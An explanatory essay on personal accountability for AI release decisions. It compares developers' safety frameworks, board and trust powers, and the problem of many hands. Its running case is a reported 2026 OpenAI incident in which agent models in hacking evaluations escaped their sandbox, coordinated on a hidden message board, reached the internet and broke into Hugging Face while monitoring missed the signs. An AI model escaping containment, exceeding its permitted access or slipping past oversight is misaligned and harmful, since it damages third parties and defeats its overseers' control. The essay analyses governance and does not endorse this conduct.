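# Which individuals at an AI developer should answer for safety

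## What a release decision is and what it means to answer for one

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, regularly have to decide whether a new model is safe enough to put to use. Researchers, safety staff, executives and directors all take part in that decision. If the model later causes serious harm, courts and regulators have familiar ways of dealing with the company. It is much less clear which people inside the company should answer personally, and for what. The question became concrete in the summer of 2026, during OpenAI's internal tests of its models' hacking ability. Models running as agents (programs that pursue long tasks with little supervision) escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other AI developers.

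People at OpenAI saw signs of trouble almost two months before the company understood them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents had reached the internet, which they should not have been able to do. On 27 June, responders traced a monitoring alert to the same message board. The staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, as Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*. After an outage on 4 July, the security team opened an incident, closed the holes it knew about and rebuilt the affected service, and the evaluations started again. The leaders handling that incident did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. Within a week the agents had broken into Hugging Face, which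 disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and its investigators connected the two events on 20 July. The company announced the connection the next day. Questions from Congress and a bill to ban superintelligence followed, as 80,000 Hours noted in *'Warning shots' for AI*.

The candidates to answer for those weeks include the team that saw the traffic in May, the staff who let the evaluation run on in June, the leaders who handled the July outage, and the executives above them all. In its post, OpenAI described the people involved by function and did not name them. To choose among them, we need to know what each could decide and what "answer for" means.

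### The stages of a release

A release decision is the choice to make a model available to users, or to use it inside the company, with a given set of safeguards. The definition has to include internal use because the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI never meant to offer to the public.

Developers differ in the details, but a release usually follows roughly the same steps. The company trains a model. Its staff, sometimes with outside evaluators, test the model for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Engineers add safeguards: they train the model to refuse some requests, build filters and monitors around it, or limit who gets access. Someone then writes up the results and recommends going ahead, waiting or adding protections. The standard is normally the company's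 safety framework, its published policy on testing models for severe risks and deciding whether to proceed. A person or committee with decision authority, meaning the power to approve or refuse a release and not just advise on it, then decides. After the launch, staff watch for misuse and failures, and the company can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model.

Much of a release decision is often settled before the approval. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, call a release "the last of potentially hundreds of decisions" and argue that earlier ones can make it inevitable, such as which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a review of how developers handle severe risks. They write that planning, which comes before any testing,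 fixes which kinds of harm get attention, how the company will measure success and how much risk it will accept. They add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse a system. If nobody plans a test, there is no result to review, and a busy approver may mistake the missing result for a reassuring one.

Suppose a tester sees an agent reach the internet from a closed environment and logs it as a minor bug. A month later, the chief executive reads a summary that lists no serious incidents and, in good faith, signs off on the release. The tester's label did more to determine the outcome than the chief executive's signature, though the tester probably didn't realize they were taking part in a release decision.

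OpenAI had built tools that read a model's written reasoning and flag bad behaviour. It ran them on many of its training runs, but not on the evaluations in this incident. OpenAI later found that the current version of these tools would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The gap in monitoring existed before anyone had an alert to judge, whether because someone chose to leave those evaluations out or because nobody had extended the monitoring to them.

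This does not excuse the executive who approves the release. An executive can ask what the tests left out and who sorted the incidents and by what rule, and can refuse to sign until those questions are answered. But it does mean that anyone who looks only at who signed will sometimes hold the wrong person responsible.

### Four things that "responsible" can mean

Much of the argument about who was responsible for an event like this mixes up four different claims.

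In one sense, a person answers for a release if something they did, or failed to do, contributed to the outcome. In the OpenAI case, the most immediate causes were AI agents. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, found that around 1,200 agents used the message board and around 700 took part in the attack (cited in Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, set up by the UN General Assembly, stressed in the summary of *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* that no human directed the individual steps. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that this account moves the blame from the people who built and ran the system to the system itself. They are right that a model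 cannot carry blame in any useful sense. But both causal claims can be true, because the agents took the steps and people had set the tasks, the access and the monitoring.

Holding a job brings a different kind of responsibility, one that begins before anything has gone wrong. The engineer on call is responsible for alerts even on a night when there are none. Likewise, a safety officer, the executive or senior employee assigned to carry out the safety framework, is responsible for it from the first day in the job.

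Answering for a decision can also mean having to explain it, when someone can require a person to say what they knew, what they decided and why. Or it can mean being punishable, when the person can lose a bonus, a post, money or, in the extreme case, their liberty. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish the two. They argue that a record of who decided what makes a person answerable, but that accountability begins only where the explanation can lead to some consequence, which may be a correction or a reform as well as a sanction. An accountable officer is a named individual who must explain a safety decision and can face consequences for it.

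One person can be responsible in some of these ways and not in others. The staff on call on 27 June had the job of judging the alert, and their judgement was one cause of what followed, but that does not settle whether they should have to defend it in public or suffer for it. A chief executive who never heard of the alert might still owe the public an explanation. OpenAI itself has used more than one of these senses. In the technical report that Sabin quotes, the company wrote that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which is a remark about causes. In the blog post it published the same day, it used "should" instead, conceding that somebody fell short of a duty without saying who.

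### Civil, criminal and regulatory liability

One legal response to harm is a civil suit, in which someone who has suffered a loss seeks compensation. They usually have to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. In a passage that Tucker and colleagues quote, the UN panel's brief lists difficulties in applying this to advanced AI, including causation, the meaning of reasonable care, and losses too large for a single firm to cover. Tucker and colleagues think the panel turns to technical remedies too quickly, because corporate liability already gives enough grounds to act.

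Criminal liability arises when the state prosecutes and convicts someone of an offence. Prosecutors must meet a higher standard of proof than in a civil case, and for most serious offences they must prove a guilty state of mind, such as intent or recklessness. Companies can be fined, and people can be fined or imprisoned. Regulatory liability arises when a company or person breaks rules that a public authority enforces. The authority may be able to act before anyone gets hurt, and depending on the statute it can impose fines, order changes or bar someone from a post.

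After the Hugging Face incident, most of the pressure fell on the company. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other state attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. The article in Tech Policy Press proposed a new corporate criminal offence.

The law treats a company as a person separate from its owners and employees. The company signs contracts, owns the models and owes damages in its own name. When an employee does wrong in the course of the job, most legal systems make the employer pay. No general rule makes employees liable for what the company owes, so an engineer who worked on a model does not owe a share of a judgment against the developer. This is also practical, because few people would take a job in which a colleague's mistake could ruin them, and an injured party would rather sue the company, which has the money and the insurance.

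Personal liability, a legal penalty or debt that falls on an individual and not only on the company, therefore needs a further legal basis. The individual may have personally committed the wrong, or a statute may attach a duty to their position. Directors and officers also owe duties of care and loyalty to the company itself. Martin Petrin, a legal scholar writing on the Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2026), distinguishes those internal duties from the company's liability to outsiders, but argues that the company's potential losses from AI harms help shape its managers' duties to it.

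### The problem of many hands

Even where the law allows a case against an individual, it may be hard to say which individual. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this difficulty, the problem of many hands, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He wrote that many government officials contribute in many ways to a decision, which makes it hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it.

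Thompson rejected two common ways of assigning blame for an organisation's failure. The first is to blame its leader. Thompson (2014) observed in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that a leader who ritually "takes responsibility" typically suffers little, and that the search for the people who made the mistakes often stops there. The second is to blame the organisation and nobody in it. This makes all its members equally at fault or excuses them all, whatever they did, and individuals must still bear the consequences of the failure and put it right.

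*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson 2017) gives the fullest version of the argument that individuals can be judged by what they did and what they could have done. It holds a person responsible for an outcome if their act or omission was a cause of it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Who counts as responsible then depends largely on how many excuses one accepts.

People in a large organisation can often say truthfully, "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". But if this excuses one person, it excuses everyone else who can say the same, and nobody is left to answer for the outcome. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary to the outcome had no other sufficient act been present. AI developers make a related excuse when they argue that a rival will release a similar model anyway. That may bear on whether a release is wise, but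 it isn't a reason for nobody to answer for it.

Ignorance excuses only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. Failing to foresee a subordinate's particular error does not excuse an executive if errors of that kind were likely, for instance because everyone was under pressure to finish quickly. Officials who say "I had no choice" usually mean that they disliked their options. An AI executive who feels bound to launch by a certain date can often still launch to fewer users or with closer monitoring, so it is fair to judge the executive on the choice among those options.

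It also helps to describe the outcome narrowly, as "letting the evaluation continue on 27 June" rather than "the Hugging Face breach", because only the narrower description identifies a few people as responsible. Official accounts tend to leave out who was responsible. Thompson faulted the US commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for using the passive voice in sentences such as "information was not shared", which don't tell readers whose job needs to change. The UN panel's press release on the OpenAI incident, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says that basic cybersecurity practices "were overlooked" but doesn't say who overlooked them.

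Thompson's tests give different results for the three groups at OpenAI. The team in May knew some of the relevant facts, but it is unclear from OpenAI's post whether the team told anyone or could have stopped the runs. The staff on call in June knew more and had a choice, though the break-in was still two weeks away and the alert may have been less clear then than it looks in hindsight. The leaders in July were in charge of the response but lacked the knowledge, which is a weaker excuse because responders had traced the message board eight days earlier. Philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees would probably call this fragmentation, which they define as different people being responsible for different features of an outcome, rather than a void, in which nobody is responsible for it.

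Thompson concedes that the method has limits. All the individual faults together may still look small beside the harm, because much of the trouble lay in how the organisation passed information around. The people who knew of a defect may not have been the ones with the power to fix it. Thompson would therefore appoint particular people, with enough independence and inside knowledge, to oversee the organisation's structure, and hold them to account if they leave a known weakness in place. He admits that this would involve more people, but their duties would be better defined.

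OpenAI says it is writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. It now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Those rules would have given the staff on call in June a firmer reason to stop. But the company did not name anyone in its post who would have to answer if the rules proved inadequate.

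## Who approves a model release under the developers' own policies

A developer's safety framework is the natural place to start looking for who could have refused a release, because the developer writes and publishes it. Most frameworks have at least a few lines on who decides. Developers use words such as "review", "oversee" and "approve" rather loosely in them, so it helps to define decision authority before reading them.

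### Authority, advice and being told

The test of a person's decision authority over a release is whether their yes or no stands when everyone else disagrees. Someone with sole authority can release the model or block it regardless of the others. Someone with only a veto can block a release but can't approve one alone. When two people must both agree to a release, each has only a veto.

The company may have to hear an adviser before it decides, but it does not have to follow the advice. Nobody has to answer the opinion of a person whom the company only consults, and a person whom it informs may learn of the decision after it has taken effect. Some people can overrule an approver. This power is most useful before the launch, because once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), other people can copy them and the developer cannot undo the release.

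Suppose the head of testing reports that a model needs another month of work, and the chief executive launches it anyway. If the head of testing could only advise, they should answer for whether the report was honest and complete, and the chief executive should answer for the launch. A head of testing who had a veto and didn't use it also shares responsibility for the launch.

### Who approves

Anthropic has the most specific procedure of the large developers. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), company experts assess the risks of its models, draft a Risk Report and collect criticism of it from colleagues. The report and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is Anthropic's safety officer. These two "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or deploy models.

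Anthropic's policy identifies both approvers by post, which is sensible in a document meant to outlast the people in it. On a natural reading, each of them has a veto. But the policy has no rule for a disagreement between them, and it does not cover who appoints the Responsible Scaling Officer or who can remove them. If the chief executive can replace an officer who refuses, the officer's veto is weaker than it looks. The officer also carries out the policy, interprets it, and receives reports of violations, so they may have to judge complaints about releases they approved. However, staff can also report to an executive outside the officer's chain of command, and a complaint about the officer must reach a director.

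The two of them approve Anthropic's Risk Report, which is published every three to six months and not with each new model, so a model can launch between reports. The officer's duties also include approving "relevant" development and deployment decisions, but the policy doesn't define which decisions are relevant. If Anthropic starts using a risky model internally between reports, the next report must explain how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable. Outsiders would learn months later how the decision was made, but might not learn who made it.

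Pausing a release involves less procedure than approving one. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic had already clarified in April that it may pause whenever it sees fit, even where its policy does not require it to. The policy has no separate procedure for starting or ending such a pause.

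OpenAI separates advice from approval more clearly. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. "OpenAI Leadership" can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the group may recommend going ahead, testing further or adding protections. The group can neither make nor veto the decision, since the leadership can also decide without it. An outsider cannot tell from the phrase "OpenAI Leadership" whether one person decided or several.

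The other developers' frameworks are less clear about who approves a release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) examined the frameworks of twelve companies, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. Microsoft's approvers are "Executive Officers (or their delegates)". Meta refers to a leadership team. Google DeepMind mentions "appropriate corporate governance bodies" that review changes to its framework, but does not make clear whether they advise or oversee. xAI is vague even about how it decides. A framework can be more specific. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, lists the four posts on its Frontier AI Governance Board, including the general counsel and the head of technology risk.

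### Who can object, and who can overrule

Whoever approves a release depends on the people who test the model, and those people can move without any change to the framework. In its first framework, OpenAI set up its Safety Advisory Group and assigned a team called Preparedness to run safety drills and help arrange outside audits. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The advisory group's place in the framework would be the same in either case.

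Anthropic has no standing advisory committee of this kind. Internal feedback on a Risk Report goes to the two approvers and then, with their decision, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company who can elect a majority of the directors. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report. An objection therefore has a fair chance of leaving some record, but the policy doesn't require the approvers to answer each objection or require a record of how either of them voted. Staff can complain anonymously if they think someone has broken the policy, but that channel doesn't cover an engineer who thinks the approvers followed every step and still made a bad decision.

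Outsiders can object too, on terms that the company sets. METR, the research group that helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expect different terms in future. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has since begun to work with "embedded evaluators", outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Such access should make it harder to keep bad news from reviewers, but reviewers who have no vote on a release can only advise, even if they have full access.

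Directors hold most of the power to overrule. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision by the leadership. At Anthropic, the board and the trust must approve a Risk Report if "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Marginal risk analysis is the argument that a company's own models add little to the risk that other developers already create. Anthropic does not say who judges whether that argument played a major role. If the chief executive and the safety officer do, they decide whether the board and the trust get a vote. Anthropic avoided this problem elsewhere in the same policy. A report counts as significantly redacted, which can trigger an outside review, if any one of the officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust thinks so.

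The table below compares the six developers. For Microsoft, Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI, it covers the 2025 frameworks, and a dash means the main findings of Stelling and colleagues contain no clear answer.

| Developer | Who recommends | Who approves | Who can overrule | What the framework identifies | What happens to dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Internal experts, who draft the Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases also the board and the trust | No general power in the policy | Two posts | Feedback goes to the approvers, then the board and the trust |
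| OpenAI (April 2025) | Safety Advisory Group | "OpenAI Leadership" | The board | A committee for advice, a general label for approval | The group can object; the leadership can decide without it |
| Microsoft (2025) | – | "Executive Officers (or their delegates)" | Little or no board role | A class of senior posts, and anyone they choose | Little or no provision |
| Meta (2025) | Leaders from several disciplines | A leadership team | Little or no board role | A team | Outside experts take part "where relevant" |
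| Google DeepMind (2025) | – | Unclear | Little or no board role | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" | Little or no provision |
| xAI (2025) | – | Unclear | Little or no board role | – | Little or no provision |

### How the rules have changed

In the first version of its policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, recounts that the company also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In October 2024 Anthropic expanded the officer's duties and stopped relying on the board to approve its tests in advance, because the best tests changed too often.

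Version 3.0, the rewrite of February 2026, went further. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer commits to doing the second on its own, arguing that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace. The approvers used to judge mainly whether the protections met a required level, but now they judge whether a model's benefits justify its risks, sometimes by comparison with rivals. This is a change of degree, since version 2.2 already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent protections. Still, the two approvers now have more discretion, so it is more important to know how each of them reasoned.

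Under version 2.2, Anthropic sent its deployment decisions and the supporting reports to the trust before going ahead. Under version 3.4, the approvers share their decision with the trust promptly after approving a Risk Report, but Anthropic doesn't promise to tell the trust before a launch. But since April 2026, the trust has been able to request an outside review, and it must approve the reviewers.

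OpenAI's approvers gained discretion in a similar way. The company had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that after the April 2025 revision, OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Somebody at OpenAI would then have to decide whether the rival's model was similar enough.

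In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. It has a section on who is responsible for managing risk, but OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for handling the most serious risks. The right to propose changes to the newer document does not include any power over releases. Those who hold this right include the head of safety systems, the chief information security officer and the general counsel, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

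In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the April 2025 framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. A model at that level needs safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and began preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

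On 1 September, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra*, which still linked to the 2025 framework, "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". Companies normally write "we", but here it covers both the advisers who assessed the model and the leaders who accepted their assessment, and the framework gives those groups different jobs.

### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the organisation SaferAI assessed what the frameworks commit each company to do, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion. Zero meant the framework didn't mention the matter, 50% that it gave decent information with important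 gaps, and 100% that it was exemplary. A firm promise scored higher than a phrase like "may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria first, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

Four of the governance criteria concern decision-making: people who own particular risks, a management-level risk committee, a protocol for deciding whether to go ahead, and a procedure for escalating problems. A separate heading covers advice and challenge, including an executive risk officer. The table gives the overall and governance scores, along with scores on two individual criteria.

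| Developer | Overall | Risk governance | Go/no-go protocol | Executive risk officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 75% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 75% | 0% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 75% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 75% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 50% or more | 0% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 75% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 10% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 50% or more | 0% |
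| Magic | 11% | 10% | 50% or more | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 50% or more | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 10% | 25% |

Most of the companies describe a procedure for deciding, but few have an executive responsible for the risk. Anthropic has such an officer, but the researchers could not tell whether the officer's role was to decide or to advise and challenge. Under Version 3.4, the officer decides, but also has to check that the company follows its policy. Microsoft scored highest on risk ownership with 75%, followed by Anthropic and NVIDIA with 50%, and seven companies scored 10% or less. A company that copied its peers' best governance provision on every point would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%, so the low scores are not simply due to AI being new.

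Six companies scored 75% for their go/no-go protocols, partly for stating who decides, yet Stelling and colleagues also conclude that it is often unclear who has the final decision or a veto. These findings probably differ because a framework can name a decision-maker in general terms without settling whose decision stands when people disagree. OpenAI, for example, scored 75% with "OpenAI Leadership" as the approver. That score is probably too generous if the aim is to identify an accountable officer.

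SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which then scored 90% on several of the benchmark's governance criteria, a connection the researchers disclose. They counted only commitments in the frameworks, which also affects the rankings. Meta comes out slightly ahead of Google DeepMind here, while a rival assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its framework, so it doesn't reflect the rewrite.

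A larger difficulty is that a framework is a written promise, and a company may do more or less than it publishes. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual public summary of a model's tests and limits. The researchers also checked whether a process exists on paper, not whether it works, so a company could raise its score by appointing a risk officer and then ignoring them.

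OpenAI scored 90% for its advisory committee, the highest of the twelve, because it described the Safety Advisory Group well. The score doesn't measure how often the group has advised against a release or how often the leadership went ahead regardless. It is also of little help in understanding the evaluation that continued on 27 June, because on-call staff chose to continue it.

There is little evidence of how these policies work in practice. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted some lapses. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. The company now also promises that an outside party will review, about once a year, only whether it followed its main procedures. Such a review could establish that both approvers signed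 a Risk Report, but it would not cover whether they were right to sign.

### "Or their delegates"

Microsoft earned its high score for risk ownership by giving designated senior executives authority over risk. However, its framework allows approval by "Executive Officers (or their delegates)", which makes it less clear who holds that authority. There are good reasons to allow delegates, since a large company has many models to approve and a delegate who has worked through the test results may judge better than an executive who has only an hour to review them.

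Suppose a vice-president approves a model as an executive officer's delegate, and the model later helps someone break into a hospital network. The officer can truthfully say that they did not make the decision. The vice-president may also be truthful in saying that they acted for the officer, within limits the officer set, on evidence other staff prepared. If the file shows only that the Executive Officers or their delegates approved the release, an investigator cannot tell which of the two to question first, or whether a third person was involved.

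The phrase also leaves open whether one officer is enough, whether a delegate can pass the decision to someone else, and whether the delegate can be the head of the team that built the model and wants to release it. An officer who picks that person has in effect approved the release without looking at any test results.

Some other frameworks also allow for more than one possible decision-maker but make it easier to identify them. At Naver, a South Korean internet company, the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision, and an outsider can at least list the members of both. At Cohere, a Canadian developer, the chief executive delegates authority over risk to the chief scientist, so outsiders know which post holds that authority before anything goes wrong.

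Microsoft could keep the bracketed wording that allows delegates and still remove most of the doubt about who answers for an approval. Before each approval, it would record which officer delegated the decision, to whom and within what limits. The officer would then answer for choosing the delegate and setting the limits, and the delegate would answer for the judgement made within them.

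## What boards and outside trusts can decide, and what they answer for

An AI developer's directors supervise the chief executive and can replace one who takes too many risks. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a body with a public mission that chooses some or all of the directors. The members of these bodies can affect how careful their developer is without reading a test result. It is harder to say whether they should answer for a particular model's release, because most of their power is in choosing who decides, and a release can go wrong even when they have chosen well.

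### Anthropic before the listing

In an ordinary company, stockholders elect the directors, which gives directors a reason to please investors. Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to make its directors less dependent on stockholders. The company wrote that it wanted directors to have the right incentives to balance stockholders' financial interests against the public benefit. The trust has places for five trustees and owns Class T stock, which pays nothing but lets the trustees elect and remove some of the directors.

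Anthropic planned for the trustees to appoint one of its five directors at first and eventually three, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Ewan Kingston, who teaches business ethics, reconstructed the later changes from public announcements. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees had become a majority of the board. In May one of them, Jay Kreps, stepped down, leaving three trust appointees among the six remaining directors.

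The trustees had still not filled that seat on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). Stockholders had elected the other three directors, who were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei (Anthropic's president) and Yasmin Razavi. The charter of the time let Dario Amodei, as chief executive, break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. He could therefore have settled a disagreement about a release between the trust's directors and the other three. The trustees could have ended that advantage by filling the seat.

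Stockholders could also overrule the trust. A large enough majority could change its terms without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would increase over time. The Harvard article called this a "failsafe" for stockholders. But Anthropic did not publish the thresholds, and a critical post from 2024, *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, pointed out that without them, nobody outside could tell how strong the trust was. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that rated Anthropic's model better than OpenAI's, although Anthropic's investors could still terminate the trust. The trust agreement was still secret in early October.

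### Anthropic after the listing

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and it listed on 19 November. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US companies file before such a sale, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | Most stockholder matters, with at most 49.9% of the vote in total | Yes |
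| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company that seven co-founders own (one share) | Most stockholder matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

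The trust now elects four of the seven directors, though one of the seats requires an extra approval. The founders' Class F share in effect decides who fills the other three. According to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026), any four of the seven founders can decide how the share votes. If most of the founders can't agree, its votes follow the split among Class A holders, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The founders' share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

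The power to overrule the trust seems to have moved as well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust with the employees' support, which would explain why Class E exists. On this reading, the trustees now have to worry about the founders and employees, where before the listing they had to worry about losing the support of large investors.

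Stockholders don't vote on Anthropic's releases, so the seven founders don't answer for them just because they have 50.1% of the vote. Dario Amodei answers for a release because he is one of its two approvers. Christopher Olah, another founder, has the same vote in Founder LLC as Amodei, but that vote alone doesn't let him approve or block a model.

The balance will change again when the founders leave. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the board will then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, a structure companies once used to fend off hostile takeovers. Ordinary stockholders will also need more time to replace directors who have done badly.

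### Whether the trust can stop a release

The trust generally can't stop a release. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, in the newsletter Popular AI (2026), Anthropic says explicitly in the S-1 that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. A few days before the filing, a Wall Street Journal story had described the trust as able to block important decisions (published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, 2026). The old charter gave the trustees advance notice of some actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, but this only gave them time to object or to press their directors to act.

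The exception is that the trust votes, alongside the board, on a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk analysis. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, counts this as a substantive safeguard, but asks who ensures that the approvals come before the launch and how the two bodies would settle a disagreement. Trustees who approve such a report accept the reasoning behind every launch that depends on it, even though they don't approve any single model, and it is fair to ask them to defend that reasoning.

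Otherwise the trustees have to work through the directors. Suppose they learn, ten days before a launch, that the head of testing thinks the model is unsafe. They can advise the chief executive to wait, or ask the four directors they elected to order a delay. Those four could outvote the other three, and Delaware law puts a company's management under the direction of its board. But these directors owe their own duties to the company and don't take orders from the trustees. If they refuse, the trustees would have to remove them, find replacements and persuade the new directors to act, all within ten days. The founders and employees might then overrule the trust.

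The directors are in a much better position to stop a release, if they hear about it. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) that he had not seen any explicit mandate for Anthropic's executives to defer to the board on a dangerous model. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Sharma describes the committee's job as helping to oversee model safety, which leaves unclear whether it sees each model before launch.

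The trustees might also struggle to judge a release if asked. In October 2026 they were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; the former central banker Ben Bernanke; and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. One seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. Before Stubbs joined, Kingston similarly worried that the trustees knew more about foreign policy and economic disruption than about losing control of AI systems. The trustees could hire advisers, and they choose their own successors, according to Anthropic's description of the trust, so they would be partly responsible for a lasting gap in expertise.

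Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, held the empty seat until August, when he left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026). Trustees who might later want a job at the company have a reason to stay on good terms with its executives, though nothing suggests that this affected Cuéllar's work as a trustee. A waiting period before trustees could join the company would make their independence more credible.

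### Who can hold the trustees to account

Most trusts have beneficiaries, who can sue a trustee for neglecting their interests. Anthropic's is a "purpose trust", which the trustees run to achieve a purpose rather than to benefit particular people, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance article. Their duty is to that purpose, so someone who loses money or a relative because of an Anthropic model is not a beneficiary and has no claim under the trust.

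Somebody else therefore has to enforce the trust agreement, and Sharma lists who can: the trustees, the company, the holder of the Class F share, and outside stockholders who together have at least 10% of the votes, not counting the founders' special share or any shares that trustees own. These stockholders must have held their shares for a year and must keep them until the case ends. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reported before the listing, a stake of that size would probably cost around $100 billion. In practice, those most able to sue a trustee are the other trustees and the company that the trustees are supposed to watch.

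A trustee owns no shares and serves a one-year term. If a trustee does the job badly, the usual penalty would be that the other trustees choose someone else. This independence was deliberate, since a trustee who could lose money from a delayed launch might hesitate to ask for one. But few people, if any, could reliably make a trustee explain a decision or face consequences for it, so a trustee is hardly an accountable officer.

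### When OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman

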